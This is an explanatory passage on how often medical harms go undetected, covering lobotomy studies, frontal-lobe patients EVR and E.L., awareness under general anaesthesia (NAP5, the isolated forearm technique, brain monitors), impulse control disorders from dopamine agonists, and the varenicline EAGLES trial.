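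The most careful study of the period was the Columbia-Greystone project, described in *Selective partial ablation of the frontal cortex* (Mettler, 1949). In 1947, doctors from Columbia University and a state hospital in New Jersey selected 48 psychotic patients. Surgeons removed chosen areas of frontal cortex from half of them, and the other half served as controls. The team tested memory, learning, attitudes and sense of smell, and sampled the patients' behaviour on the wards. They found no evidence of a permanent change in any intellectual function.

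This was much better evidence than Moniz's because it had a control group and several kinds of measurement. It was still a small study of people who were already very ill. With 24 patients in each group and a single round of IQ testing, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the groups differed by about 12 points on average. Comparing patients with their own earlier scores would have made smaller differences easier to detect, though how much easier depends on how steady those scores were. Six of the controls later had lobotomies, which made long-term comparison harder.

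Other researchers disagreed. Ward Halstead, who studied people with brain tumours, had concluded in 1947 that the frontal lobes were essential to what he called biological intelligence. *After Leucotomy* describes a study by Asenath Petrie, who gave 27 patients a wide range of tests before surgery and again three and nine months later. On the whole they became less neurotic and did worse on intellectual tests, although scores on most of the sub-tests did not change significantly. *Changes in Porteus Maze Scores of Brain-Operated Schizophrenics After an Eight-Year Interval* groups earlier studies by whether they found no loss, a temporary loss or a significant loss. The tests of the time could therefore detect some of the damage, but they were insensitive enough for a competent team to find none.

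### A man who passed everything

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, of the University of Iowa, described a patient they called EVR. He had been a successful accountant and a respected member of his church. When he was 35, surgeons removed a large tumour along with the underside and part of the inner surface of both frontal lobes.

He then went into business with a man his family had warned him about, and went bankrupt. He lost several jobs. His wife left him, and he remarried against advice and was soon divorced a second time. He could take hours to decide where to eat, because he compared the menus and seating plans of one restaurant after another.

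Clinicians found almost nothing wrong when they examined EVR. His measured intelligence was in the superior range and his memory was good. He even passed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists used specifically to find frontal damage. In this test, people sort cards by a rule they have to work out, and the examiner changes the rule without telling them. Some people who dealt with EVR suspected he was malingering.

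EVR's scores would surprise nobody today, because these tests are known to miss damage like his. *Neuropsychology of prefrontal cortex* (Siddiqui, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2008) points out that people with large injuries to the front of the brain can score normally on tests of memory and intelligence, and that card sorting sometimes misses these injuries too.

The people who suspected EVR of malingering were therefore wrong to let normal results from tests that could not detect the damage outweigh warning signs such as his bankruptcy, lost jobs and two divorces.

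### Tests built from known cases

Researchers knew that EVR was impaired in daily life, so they could use him to check new tests. Hebb and Penfield had lacked such a patient. In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues published a test now called the Iowa Gambling Task. The player receives $2,000 in play money and sees four decks of cards. Every card wins money, but some also carry a fine. The player turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any deck, without knowing when the game will end.

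| Deck | Win on each card | Fines in ten cards | Total fines | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | lose $250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | lose $250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | gain $250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | gain $250 |

Decks A and B look better at first because they pay twice as much. Healthy players sample all four decks and gradually move to C and D. EVR and other patients with similar damage kept returning to A and B, and they did no better when they played again months later. *Emotion-based learning* (Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) says that many such patients came to understand which decks were bad, and that some kept choosing those decks even while saying they were bad. An examiner who only asked them about the game would have missed the problem.

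In later experiments the Iowa group measured how much players sweated. Before choosing from a risky deck, healthy players began to sweat slightly, but the patients did not. The group concluded that emotion guides people towards good choices before they can explain them. Other researchers found that healthy players know more than this implies, as most could name the good decks by the fiftieth card.

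There is also doubt about what the task measures. The bad decks look good at first, so a player has to abandon an early preference, and someone who finds that difficult might fail for that reason alone. The task can pick out patients like EVR even if the Iowa group was wrong about why they fail it.

In London in 1991, Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess studied three people with frontal injuries who had high IQs but could not manage everyday life. Two of the three also did well on the usual tests for frontal damage. Shallice and Burgess suspected that the way the tests were given helped these patients. An examiner sets one problem at a time, says when to start and explains what counts as finishing, so patients don't have to organize the work themselves.

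The researchers gave each patient a list of eight errands to do in a shopping street. Most were simple, such as buying a loaf of brown bread. One was to be at a certain place 15 minutes after the start. Another was to find out four facts, including the price of a pound of tomatoes, and post them on a card. The patients could do the errands in any order, but the rules included spending as little as possible and not entering a shop without buying something. The researchers followed them and recorded what they did.

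In a second test, held indoors, the patients had 15 minutes for six tasks, such as sums and naming pictures, and could score well only by doing some of each. None of this was difficult, and healthy people managed it reasonably well. The patients broke rules, left errands undone and tended to spend too long on one task. The impairment showed in how they planned and organized their affairs, which Hebb and Penfield had suggested examining half a century earlier.

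Both teams checked their tests on people known to have the problem, as epidemiologists do with an infection test. The results therefore show how well the tests find damage like EVR's, but not how well they find other kinds of damage.

### A healthy half that covers for the other

In August 2012 a steel bar more than two and a half metres long fell from the fifth floor of a Brazilian building site and went through the head of a 24-year-old worker, E.L. It destroyed much of the front of his right frontal lobe. He was back at work in November. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* (de Freitas, Monteiro and colleagues, 2022) reports a nine-year study of him. Gage was an American railway foreman who survived a similar accident in 1848.

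E.L. passed the Iowa Gambling Task, the card sorting test and a test of divided attention. His intelligence was normal, and the researchers learned of no trouble in his family or at work. He did develop epilepsy about a year after the accident. One of the clearest signs of damage appeared when he had to do two things at once. He could tap his thumb and forefinger together about 41 times a minute with either hand alone, but only 29 times with both hands, a drop of more than 32% by the researchers' comparison with healthy people. His left hand also lost its coordination when he used both.

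He also did badly on some tests of memory and of switching attention, and the drug he took for epilepsy may have contributed. The paper refers to impairments in his decision-making that the standard tests missed, but offers no other evidence of them. His decision-making may have been unimpaired, as the tests indicated.

The researchers learned more from a further experiment than from the tapping. They used magnetic pulses to disturb parts of E.L.'s undamaged left frontal lobe for up to an hour. Pulses at one spot made him much worse at redrawing a complicated figure from memory, but had no such effect on ten healthy people. Pulses at another spot made him apathetic within minutes. His score on a scale of such symptoms rose from 0 to 45 out of 125, while four healthy people stayed at 0.

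The left side of his brain had probably been compensating for the right. His normal scores were genuine, but they depended on this compensation, which ordinary tests did not reveal. To detect it, the researchers had to remove it temporarily rather than just observe his behavior.

### What counted as evidence

Many people saw the harm done by lobotomy. Cid saw it within months of the first operations, and in 1949 another doctor, J. L. Hoffman, wrote that nurses and doctors repeatedly described patients as dull, apathetic, childlike and without initiative. The detection probability was fairly high for people who lived or worked with the patients, but it was low in the published evaluations because these counted deaths, discharges and IQ points. This suggests that the failure lay in what doctors accepted as evidence, and that surgeons' assurances that they meant well carried too much weight.

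That objection is largely right, but the doctors had some reason to discount these reports. The patients had been seriously ill before surgery, and many psychiatrists believed that years in an institution made people apathetic anyway. Without a comparison group, a nurse who called a patient listless could not tell whether the operation was the cause. Kolb's complaint about vague and second-hand judgements applied to unfavourable reports as much as to favourable ones.

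The harm also looked like success, because a violent patient who became placid was easier to nurse. Baur (2013), in *Family influence and psychiatric care*, quotes a superintendent in Devon who counted relief for the nursing staff among the benefits. She notes that the doctors who gave the new treatments of that period also judged them. Some of the Devon patients later returned to hospital with a diagnosis that named the harm, "post-leucotomy personality disorder".

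Not all families gave the same warning. In Devon, relatives increasingly asked for the operation, particularly after the radio reported Moniz's Nobel Prize. The patients were little help. Walter Freeman, the leading American lobotomist, wrote in 1949 that most of them denied having had an operation at all.

Even in 1936, doctors could have gathered better evidence by asking relatives and nurses the same questions about the initiative, affection and daily habits of patients who had the operation and of similar patients who did not. Someone outside the surgeon's team could then have compared the answers a year or two later. This would probably have revealed changes as large as the ones Cid and Rylander described, but it would have been much less likely to reveal damage like E.L.'s, which his family and workmates had not noticed.

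## General anaesthesia: awareness that the drugs make patients forget

A patient who is awake during surgery may show no visible sign of it and may remember nothing afterwards, whereas relatives and nurses could see how lobotomy patients had changed.

A general anaesthetic should keep the patient unconscious, prevent memories from forming, block pain and stop movement. Anaesthetists usually combine several drugs to do this. An injected drug such as propofol, or an inhaled gas, makes the patient unconscious and prevents new memories, and painkillers reduce pain. In just under half of British cases the anaesthetist also gives a muscle relaxant, which paralyses the patient and makes it easier to pass a breathing tube into the windpipe (intubation).

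Muscle relaxants don't cause unconsciousness. If the patient is getting too little anaesthetic, the relaxant prevents the movement that would be the most obvious warning. Memory is also an unreliable sign of awareness, because anaesthetics generally block memory at lower doses than consciousness. Between those doses, a patient can be awake and form no lasting memory. The effects on memory and consciousness also have partly separate causes. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a 2026 review, describes mice that lacked one type of receptor. The anaesthetic etomidate sedated them as much as ordinary mice but did not impair their memory.

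A patient who lay still during surgery and remembers nothing may have been unconscious, or may have been awake but paralysed and then forgotten it. Researchers have counted cases of awareness in three ways, with very different results.

### Waiting for patients to report it

The largest study is the fifth National Audit Project (NAP5). *Accidental Awareness during General Anaesthesia in the United Kingdom and Ireland* (Pandit and Cook, 2014) describes how a coordinator in every public hospital passed on each new report of awareness that reached staff over one year. A panel reviewed 300 reports in detail. A separate survey estimated how many general anaesthetics British hospitals gave in a year. In the chapter on rates in *NAP5 Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, Cook and Pandit divide the 141 reports that the panel judged certain, probable or possible by about 2.77 million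 anaesthetics, which gives a rate of 1 in 19,600.

The rate of reported awareness was 1 in 8,200 with a muscle relaxant and 1 in 135,900 without one. Most episodes lasted less than five minutes. About half of the patients described the episode neutrally, and the rest found it distressing, especially if they had felt paralysed. Of all the patients, 41% had moderate or severe psychological effects later.

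Some reports arrived very late, one of them 62 years after the operation. Staff had also dismissed reports. A woman the report calls Sandra woke during dental surgery at age 12, unable to move, and thought she was about to die. When one arm came free, she punched the surgeon. She told the staff straight afterwards and repeated conversations she had heard, but they insisted she had imagined it. For about fifteen years she had nightmares about a monster that paralysed her.

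### Asking every patient

Researchers can instead interview every patient after surgery. They usually use the Brice interview, published in 1970. Interviewers ask for the last thing the patient remembers before going to sleep, the first thing on waking, and anything in between. They also ask about dreams and the worst part of the operation, and they often repeat the interview, up to three times over a month. For decades, studies using this method have found awareness in about 1 or 2 patients per 1,000.

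The choice of question greatly affects how much awareness is detected. In *Detection method of intraoperative awareness*, researchers randomly assigned patients to be asked either the Brice questions or whether they were satisfied with their anaesthetic. The Brice questions detected awareness in 0.6% of patients at first and 0.4% a day later, while the satisfaction question detected none. The trial was small for such a rare event, so the zero is weak evidence by itself, but an earlier comparison found awareness in 0.1% of patients with the Brice interview and 0.02% with routine quality checks.

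### Asking during the operation

The third method doesn't depend on memory. In the isolated forearm technique, which Michael Tunstall introduced in the 1970s for caesarean sections, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm before injecting the muscle relaxant. The cuff stops the drug from reaching that forearm, so the patient can still move the hand. Someone then asks the patient to squeeze, and to squeeze twice if in pain. Researchers call a patient who responds "connected", meaning conscious of the outside world.

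In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Robert Sanders and colleagues tried this on 260 adults at six hospitals, just after intubation. Twelve patients (4.6%) responded, and five of them signalled pain. The researchers questioned 253 of the 260 after surgery, and none remembered anything from the operation.

The patients who responded were younger on average, so Richard Lennertz, Sanders and colleagues repeated the test on 338 people aged 18 to 40 at ten hospitals. Thirty-seven (11%) responded, and about half of them signalled pain. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), nobody remembered the commands, though one participant clearly remembered the surgery. An hour after waking, participants also took a memory test on 16 words they had heard under anaesthesia.

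Some hand movements may have been coincidence, so the researchers also read out nonsense statements. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Medical Brief's *More patients than thought are conscious in surgery, especially women*, 13 people moved after a command but not after nonsense, and four did the reverse. That difference is only just statistically significant. Two squeezes in answer to a question about pain are harder to dismiss as coincidence.

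Older studies found much higher rates. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018), in *Isolated forearm technique*, pooled 22 studies, including the one from 2017, and counted 393 responders among 1,131 patients, or 35%. This figure is probably a poor guide to ordinary surgery, because the studies were of low quality, many of the patients were having caesareans, and the reviewers judged nearly half of the drug regimens too light. In the studies that assessed memory, 6% of patients remembered something, which is also far above the rate in routine practice.

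The technique can also miss consciousness, because a patient can be conscious without responding. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers gave healthy men an anaesthetic until they stopped responding, then woke them and asked what they had just experienced. Most reported an internal experience, such as a dream, with no sign that they had been aware of the room. The distinction matters for surgery because patients generally want to avoid experiencing the operation and are less concerned about dreaming.

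### How many cases go unreported

If interviews find every remembered case, the probability that such a case is spontaneously reported is the report rate divided by the interview rate. An interview rate of 1 or 2 cases per 1,000 makes that probability 2.5% to 5%. Cook and Pandit estimate about one report for every 40 cases.

An average hides how much this varies. Their chapter also quotes earlier interview studies of particular groups of patients, which allow the same division:

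| Patients | Spontaneous reports (NAP5) | Interviews | Share of remembered cases reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 19,600 | 1 or 2 in 1,000 | 2.5% to 5% |
| Caesarean section | 1 in 670 | 1 in 384 | 57% |
| Heart surgery (reports include chest surgery) | 1 in 8,600 | about 1 in 43 | 0.5% |
| Children | 1 in 61,100 | 1 in 135 | 0.2% |

These figures are rough, because NAP5 had only 12 reports after caesareans and eight from children, and the interview studies were done at other times and places. But the differences are large enough to change which patients seem to be at risk. Children appear about a third as likely as the average patient to be aware in spontaneous reports, but several times more likely in interviews. Many people who were aware as children said nothing to the hospital until they were adults.

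Cook and Pandit suggest two reasons why patients may not report awareness. The experience may seem too trivial to mention, as it did to one man who told an interviewer about his but saw no point in discussing it further. It may also be too traumatic, and some people who contacted NAP5 had for decades avoided anything that reminded them of the operation. Nobody knows how common each reason is, so we can't assume that the unreported experiences were either mild or severe.

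Spontaneous reporting detects a far smaller share of cases when measured against the forearm studies. The fairest comparison uses NAP5's rate of 1 in 8,200 for patients who had a muscle relaxant. If every response to command counted as a case, patients would report about 1 in 380 cases on the 2017 figures and 1 in 900 on the figures for young adults.

There is no record that any of the 49 responders in the two studies remembered the commands. By the rule of three, at most about 6% of such patients would remember, so interviews would miss at least about 94% of them.

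These ratios are not strictly detection probabilities, because the three methods count different events. NAP5 counted people who remembered being aware at any stage, including while waking up, and reported it. Interviews count people who remember when asked, and may include some false memories. The two forearm studies counted people who could follow an instruction in the few minutes after intubation, and would have missed anyone who woke later. Pandit and Cook advise anaesthetists who quote a risk to patients to say whether it comes from spontaneous reports or from active questioning.

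### Does it matter if nobody remembers?

Some definitions of awareness exclude the forearm responders. *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness*, a 2025 review, defines awareness as being conscious during surgery and remembering it later. That definition suits doctors who want to prevent lasting trauma, but it leaves out patients who were conscious and then forgot.

In *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (2025), Jaideep Pandit, who led NAP5, doubts that the responders were awake in the ordinary sense, because they hardly ever use the free hand to attract attention. They lie still through surgery, squeeze when asked, and show no anxiety later. By contrast, lightly anaesthetised patients who have had no muscle relaxant may jerk or grimace when the surgeon cuts, but in two studies with 300 patients in total, none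 moved on command.

He proposes that when the lower parts of the brain signal the body to move, they also send a copy of the signal to the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cortex compares the copy with what the body then feels, and if the two match, it can stay quiet. In a fully paralysed patient nothing moves, so the mismatch grows and rouses the cortex, sometimes to the point of terror. A patient with one working hand is roused enough to understand a command, but because the squeeze succeeds, the arousal goes no further.

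Pandit admits that he fitted this theory to known results and that it doesn't yet make a testable prediction. He also acknowledges that forearm patients may be calm because somebody told them beforehand what to expect. None out of 300 unparalysed patients is clearly lower than 4.6%, but this comparison also has a weakness, because those patients were breathing for themselves, whereas the 2017 team tested people who had just had a tube pushed into the windpipe.

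Even if Pandit's theory is right, it isn't very reassuring about routine surgery. British anaesthetists use the forearm technique in about 0.03% of general anaesthetics. Almost every other patient who gets a muscle relaxant can't move either hand, and the theory implies that the same light anaesthetic would distress those patients more. Forearm patients may be calm partly because the test leaves them able to move a hand.

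Pain is also hard to reconcile with the view that nothing bad happened. If a patient understands the question and squeezes twice, the natural interpretation is that the patient is in pain, whether or not they will remember it. Sanders told the University of Sydney that patients expect to be unconscious and free of pain. He and Lennertz also stressed that anaesthesia is safe and that the patients had no memory of responding, which is a fair point about lasting harm. Forgotten pain is surely less bad than pain that causes fifteen years of nightmares, but the patient still did not get what they agreed to.

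Awareness could have lasting effects even if the patient has no conscious memory of it. People can retain information from surgery that affects their performance on later tests, although this doesn't prove they were conscious when they took it in. A patient with unexplained anxiety after an operation would have no reason to report awareness and would answer no in a Brice interview.

Hospitals can act before the dispute is settled. In the study of young adults, patients had less than half the odds of responding when anaesthetists gave the drug continuously between the first dose and intubation, instead of relying on a single injection.

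### What brain monitors add

A monitor that could detect consciousness directly would not depend on what patients remember. The best-known monitor calculates the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100, from electrical activity measured on the forehead. Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery.

*Bispectral index-guided versus standard anaesthesia monitoring for intraoperative awareness prevention* summarises the trials, which gave mixed results. In B-Aware, monitoring cut awareness among high-risk patients by 82% compared with routine care. Two later trials, B-Unaware and BAG-RECALL, compared the monitor with an alarm that sounds when the patient is breathing out too little anaesthetic gas, and found no advantage. Perhaps any reliable warning of a low dose helps, and the brain monitor adds little to the cheaper gas alarm. But the gas alarm is useless when the anaesthetic is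 given through a vein, and Pandit and Cook thought gas monitoring would have been impractical or ineffective in about three-quarters of the cases reported to NAP5.

All three trials counted awareness that patients remembered. The monitor looks weaker when tested against the forearm technique. In the 2017 study, responders had an average reading of 54 before intubation and 52 after it, which was higher than the other patients' but within the recommended range. *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia* (Gaskell, Hight and colleagues, 2017) found that patients could respond deliberately while their brain waves showed a pattern typical of anaesthesia. When researchers gave only a muscle relaxant to fully awake volunteers, the volunteers' readings fell as low as 44. Part of the signal seems to come from muscle, so paralysis can make a conscious patient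 look anaesthetised on the monitor.

Researchers don't yet know whether anaesthesia given entirely through a vein carries more risk of awareness than gas. *ETHER*, a 2026 proposal for sharing surgical data across Europe, describes a trial called THRIVE that is enrolling 13,000 patients to find out. Researchers would expect to find between 13 and 26 cases in a trial of that size if they interviewed patients and detected awareness at the usual rate, but fewer than one if they waited for patients to come forward.

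## Two drugs that act on the mind: one harm missed, one suspicion cleared

Unlike a patient paralysed for surgery, people who take pills at home can report a side effect to their doctor at any time, but they will do so only if they notice a change, think it worth mentioning and suspect the drug. Many people taking dopamine agonists for Parkinson's disease began to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, but the drugs had been on sale for about ten years before British regulators advised doctors to warn of this. Reports of suicidal and aggressive behaviour in people taking varenicline, a drug for giving up smoking, soon led to an official warning, but a large trial later found no significant increase in psychiatric problems.

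### How a drug for movement can change desires

In Parkinson's disease, the brain cells that make dopamine gradually die. Dopamine helps control movement, so patients become slow, stiff and shaky. The main treatment, levodopa, turns into dopamine in the brain. Dopamine agonists instead directly activate the same receptors as dopamine. The US approved the two best-known, pramipexole and ropinirole, in 1997. Doctors also prescribe them for restless legs syndrome, an urge to move the legs that can ruin sleep.

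Dopamine also affects motivation and learning from rewards. According to one theory, the disease early on damages the upper striatum, a brain region that serves movement, but largely spares the lower striatum, which deals with reward. A dose that is right for the upper part may then be too high for the lower. Pramipexole and ropinirole may overdose the lower part more than levodopa does, because they favour a type of receptor that is common in the reward areas. In experiments, untreated patients learned normally from punishments but poorly from rewards, and dopamine agonists reversed the pattern. Someone who feels wins more strongly and learns less from losses has more reason to keep gambling.

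Doctors call the resulting behaviours impulse control disorders. Jean-Michel, a French patient, described his in an April 2026 AFP report published by Boursorama, *Pour les malades de Parkinson, le délicat sujet des effets secondaires*. He began playing games on his phone and was eventually making up to 500 payments a month, of €50 to €100 each. He lost all his savings just as he was retiring. His addiction began six years after his diagnosis, and a psychiatrist finally connected it with pramipexole.

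In the American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018), the neurologist Laura Boylan says patients may not report the behaviour because they are ashamed, do not connect it with their illness, or do not consider it a problem. The last reason is the worst for anyone relying on patients' reports, because a new wish to go to the races feels like any other wish, and the patient can usually explain it. The first signs may even look like recovery. Valérie Mesnage, a Paris neurologist, told AFP that the drugs can revive a vitality that younger patients have lost, and that this effect can turn into a disorder.

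Some patients do feel that the desire is not their own. Emma, a British woman who took ropinirole for restless legs, said that something seemed to be controlling her. But she did not suspect the drug until her husband looked it up and found a BBC report, according to the Hungarian news site hirado.hu (*„Tönkretette az életem”*, 2026). By then she had lost at least £30,000 gambling. She had earlier mentioned both her gambling addiction and the ropinirole on a form for her doctor's practice, but her doctor had not connected them either.

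### What the approval trials asked

The main trials behind the approvals lasted about six months and measured how well patients moved and managed daily tasks. They used the standard rating scale for Parkinson's disease, which then had four questions about the mind, covering intellect, depression, motivation, and disordered thinking such as hallucinations. Specialists added a question about gambling, sex and similar behaviour only when they revised the scale in 2008.

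Patients in the trials could still have mentioned a problem unprompted, but people don't reliably report even harmless-sounding symptoms. The US label for long-acting pramipexole, reproduced by DrugCentral, warns that patients may not acknowledge sleepiness until asked about it directly. They are presumably less willing to mention that they have started visiting prostitutes.

Later figures give a rough idea of what the trials could have found. In a French study that began in 2009, new disorders appeared at a rate of 119 a year per 1,000 people who had taken dopamine agonists and 26 per 1,000 people who never had. At those rates, a six-month trial with 200 people on the drug and 200 on placebo would produce about 12 new cases in the first group and three in the second. The real difference would probably have been smaller, because the risk grows with time. In a small American study, the typical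 patient who developed a disorder had been taking the drug for 23 months. Even so, some people in the approval trials probably did develop a disorder, but the rating scale didn't prompt anyone to ask about it.

### From case reports to 3,090 interviews

In 2000, ropinirole's maker, GSK, learned that a 63-year-old man had sexually assaulted a seven-year-old girl while taking the drug and had gone to prison. According to hirado.hu's account of the BBC's findings, the company included the case in a safety report in 2003. The first warnings about increased sexual desire came in 2007. A single crime is weak evidence against a drug, since men who take no drugs commit such crimes too, but it was a good reason to ask other patients whether their sexual behaviour had changed.

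Doctors began to publish cases in the early 2000s, mostly of gambling. In 2005 researchers at the Mayo Clinic described a link they called "striking", according to The Pharma Letter's *Mayo Clinic study finds "striking" link between Parkinson's drugs and gambling*. That November, Britain's regulator asked the other EU states whether they had received reports of compulsive gambling or increased libido, according to its assessment, *Dopamine agonists pathological gambling and increased libido*. These cases suggested a problem, but nobody could calculate a rate from them, because nobody knew how many other patients had kept quiet about the same behaviour.

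The DOMINION study set out to measure the rate. Daniel Weintraub, a psychiatrist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues interviewed 3,090 patients at 46 specialist centres in the United States and Canada. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* explains that the researchers picked patients at random from those attending scheduled appointments, which avoided the bias of studying people who had come to complain. Interviewers asked every patient about gambling, sex, buying and binge eating.

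MDedge's *Dopa Therapy May Up Impulse Disorders in PD* reports results Weintraub presented in 2008. About 17% of patients taking a dopamine agonist had at least one current impulse disorder, compared with 7% of patients not taking one. The rates were similar for pramipexole (18%) and ropinirole (16%), so the whole class of drugs probably has the problem. Boehringer Ingelheim, which makes pramipexole, paid for the study. If anything, that makes the result more convincing, since the company had no commercial reason to want it.

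Even direct questions can miss cases. At the same congress, the Baltimore neurologist Howard Weiss reported on 165 patients in ordinary neurology practices. He found a current or past disorder in 23 of them, and only 10 of those cases were known before the study. Routine care therefore had a detection probability of at most 43%, and less if Weiss missed some cases himself. In 12 of the 23, the diagnosis depended on information from a relative. One man said he had no reason to go to the racetrack because he didn't gamble, although his daughter had reported that he was spending large sums there. A churchgoing woman said she didn't believe in gambling, but when somebody asked about lottery tickets, she admitted to buying $200 worth a week.

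### Why the French figures are so much higher

Ten years after DOMINION's first results, Corvol and colleagues (2018) reported a much higher figure in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*. For up to five years, specialists held yearly interviews with 411 French patients who had had the disease for five years or less. Of the 306 patients who began without a disorder, an estimated 46% would develop one within five years. The estimate was 51.5% for people who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12.4% for people who never had.

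Most of the difference arises because DOMINION counted people who had a disorder on the day of the interview, while Corvol's team counted everyone who developed one at any time in five years, including people who later recovered. By DOMINION's method, the French patients look less unusual, since about 20% had a disorder at the start and 33% after five years. The count of everyone affected over the five years matters more to a patient deciding whether to start the drug, because a disorder that lasts eighteen months can still use up a person's savings.

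The five-year figure is also an estimate. Only 94 of the 306 patients (31%) developed a disorder during the study, but the average patient stayed in it for just over three years, so the researchers had to allow for cases that would have appeared later. For people who had taken the drugs, the plausible range is 42% to 62%. MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought* reports only four cases among people who had never taken the drugs, so the estimate for that group is much less certain, with a range of 5% to 30%.

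The measured rate also depends on which behaviours a study counts. Corvol's team included obsessive hobbies and compulsive creativity, according to an article reprinted on the blog Our Parkinson's Place (2018). *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, added compulsive use of the medicines themselves. It found at least one such behaviour in about 45% of patients at the time they answered, more than twice the rate at the start of Corvol's French study.

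| Behaviour | DOMINION, patients on agonists | French study, all patients at the start | PRISM, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 3.5% | 4% | 4.2% |
| Buying | 7.2% | 5% | 15.1% |
| Sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 9% | 11.7% |
| Eating | 5.6% | 11% | 23.2% |
| At least one | 17% | 20% | about 45% |

The three studies found nearly the same rates of problem gambling, but their rates of compulsive eating differed by a factor of four. Problem gambling leaves evidence such as bank statements and debts, while whether someone is counted as a compulsive eater depends much more on the questionnaire's definition, and perhaps on how comfortable the person is with the interviewer. The patients also differed between studies, so definitions can't explain every gap. Still, quoting a single rate for "impulse control disorders" hides a choice about what to count.

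Corvol thought his study might overstate the risk for patients in general. His patients were 62 on average, fairly young for Parkinson's disease, and nearly 87% had taken a dopamine agonist. Younger people are more likely both to get these drugs and to develop the disorders. In *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (2020), Binck, Pauly and colleagues studied 470 patients in Luxembourg and found rates of 15.4% with dopamine agonists and 6.9% without, almost the same as DOMINION's.

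Younger age or some other difference between the groups is very unlikely to explain the whole effect, even though none of these studies assigned the drugs at random. Corvol's team found that the risk rose with both the dose and the length of treatment. They also followed 30 people with a disorder who stopped taking the drugs, and half had recovered after a year. Newly diagnosed, untreated patients seem no more prone to these behaviours than healthy people. The drugs also have similar effects in people without Parkinson's disease, including patients with restless legs and, according to the University of Birmingham's *New study links increased risk of impulse control disorders to dopamine treatment*, patients with pituitary tumours.

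### Warnings that patients did not hear

The detection probability has risen less than one might expect since researchers measured this side effect, even though doctors can now ask about it. British regulators have advised doctors since 2007 to warn everyone who takes these drugs. Yet in a 2025 audit, one patient in four had no recorded discussion of impulsive behaviour in the previous year, according to Parkinson's UK's *Spotlight on impulse control behaviours and disorders in people with Parkinson's*.

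The written warnings were also misleading. Parkinson's UK reports that some leaflets implied that fewer than 1 patient in 100 would have these problems. More than 250 people, including police officers, doctors and a bank's head of risk management, came forward during a year-long BBC investigation. After the investigation, the regulator agreed in 2026 to change the description to "common" and began reviewing the warnings for eight dopamine agonists. British officials said the warnings had taken years because they must examine all the available evidence. That justifies delay in 2003, when there was little evidence to examine, but it can't explain why a leaflet was still wrong 18 years after DOMINION.

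French regulators found a different problem with the leaflets. Most give the frequency of these disorders as "unknown", which readers could take to mean very rare. In May 2026 the French medicines agency explained that "unknown" means only that nobody could calculate the frequency, as Destination Santé's *Maladie de Parkinson* (2026) reports. For pramipexole in Parkinson's disease, the agency puts the frequency at up to 1 in 10.

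The agency also told doctors to question relatives as well as patients, because a disorder can develop gradually without the patient noticing. VIDAL's *Sécuriser l'usage des médicaments dopaminergiques* includes this advice and a survey by the charity France Parkinson, in which 37% of 6,832 respondents reported a disorder. People who have had a bad experience are more likely to answer such a survey, so 37% may be too high. The advice about relatives has better support, including Weiss's 12 cases.

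Doctors still have reasons to prescribe the drugs now that the harm is better detected. The drugs often work well, some patients can't manage on levodopa alone, and stopping them can cause severe anxiety and depression. Mesnage refuses them to some patients, typically younger men who drink, smoke and already gamble a little. Doctors can make such decisions only because someone eventually asked patients what they were doing with their money.

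### Varenicline and the EAGLES trial

Varenicline partly activates the receptors that nicotine acts on, which eases craving and makes cigarettes less rewarding. It went on sale in the United States in 2006. Reports soon followed that some users had become depressed, hostile or suicidal, and that some had killed themselves. In 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required a boxed warning, its most prominent label warning, for both varenicline and bupropion, an antidepressant that also helps people stop smoking.

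The FDA had reason to worry, but the reports were hard to interpret. Everyone who took varenicline was a smoker trying to quit. Quitting can itself make people irritable and low, and smokers have a higher suicide rate than other people. Some would have become suicidal even on a placebo, and their doctors might well have blamed the placebo. Publicity adds to the confusion, because doctors who have read about a side effect are more likely to report it.

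A trial can solve this problem by giving a placebo to similar people who are also trying to stop smoking. The FDA and its European counterpart asked for such a trial, according to *Efficacy and safety of pharmacotherapies for smoking cessation in anxiety disorders*. That trial, EAGLES, ran from November 2011 to January 2015 at 140 centres in 16 countries. Pfizer and GSK, the makers of varenicline and bupropion, paid for it.

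Researchers randomly assigned 8,144 smokers, with and without psychiatric illnesses, to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or placebo. Each person received two kinds of tablet and a patch, at most one of which contained an active drug, so neither the smokers nor the staff knew who was taking what. *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events* reports 12 weeks of treatment and another 12 weeks of follow-up.

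The trial's main purpose was to look for psychiatric harm. Before it began, the researchers listed 16 kinds of problem, made up of 261 medical terms, according to *Medication-assisted quit rates in participants with smoking-related diseases in EAGLES*. This stopped anyone from choosing a definition afterwards that made a drug look safe or dangerous. During the trial, staff asked participants about their mental state instead of waiting for complaints.

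The trial found no significant increase in these problems with varenicline or bupropion, compared with patches or placebo, in smokers with or without psychiatric illness. Varenicline also helped more people stop smoking than any other treatment in the trial, according to *Tobacco use disorder in patients with other mental disorders*. The results came out in 2016, and the FDA removed varenicline's boxed warning that December. Smoking kills far more people than varenicline could plausibly have harmed, so a warning that deterred smokers from taking the most effective drug may well have caused deaths.

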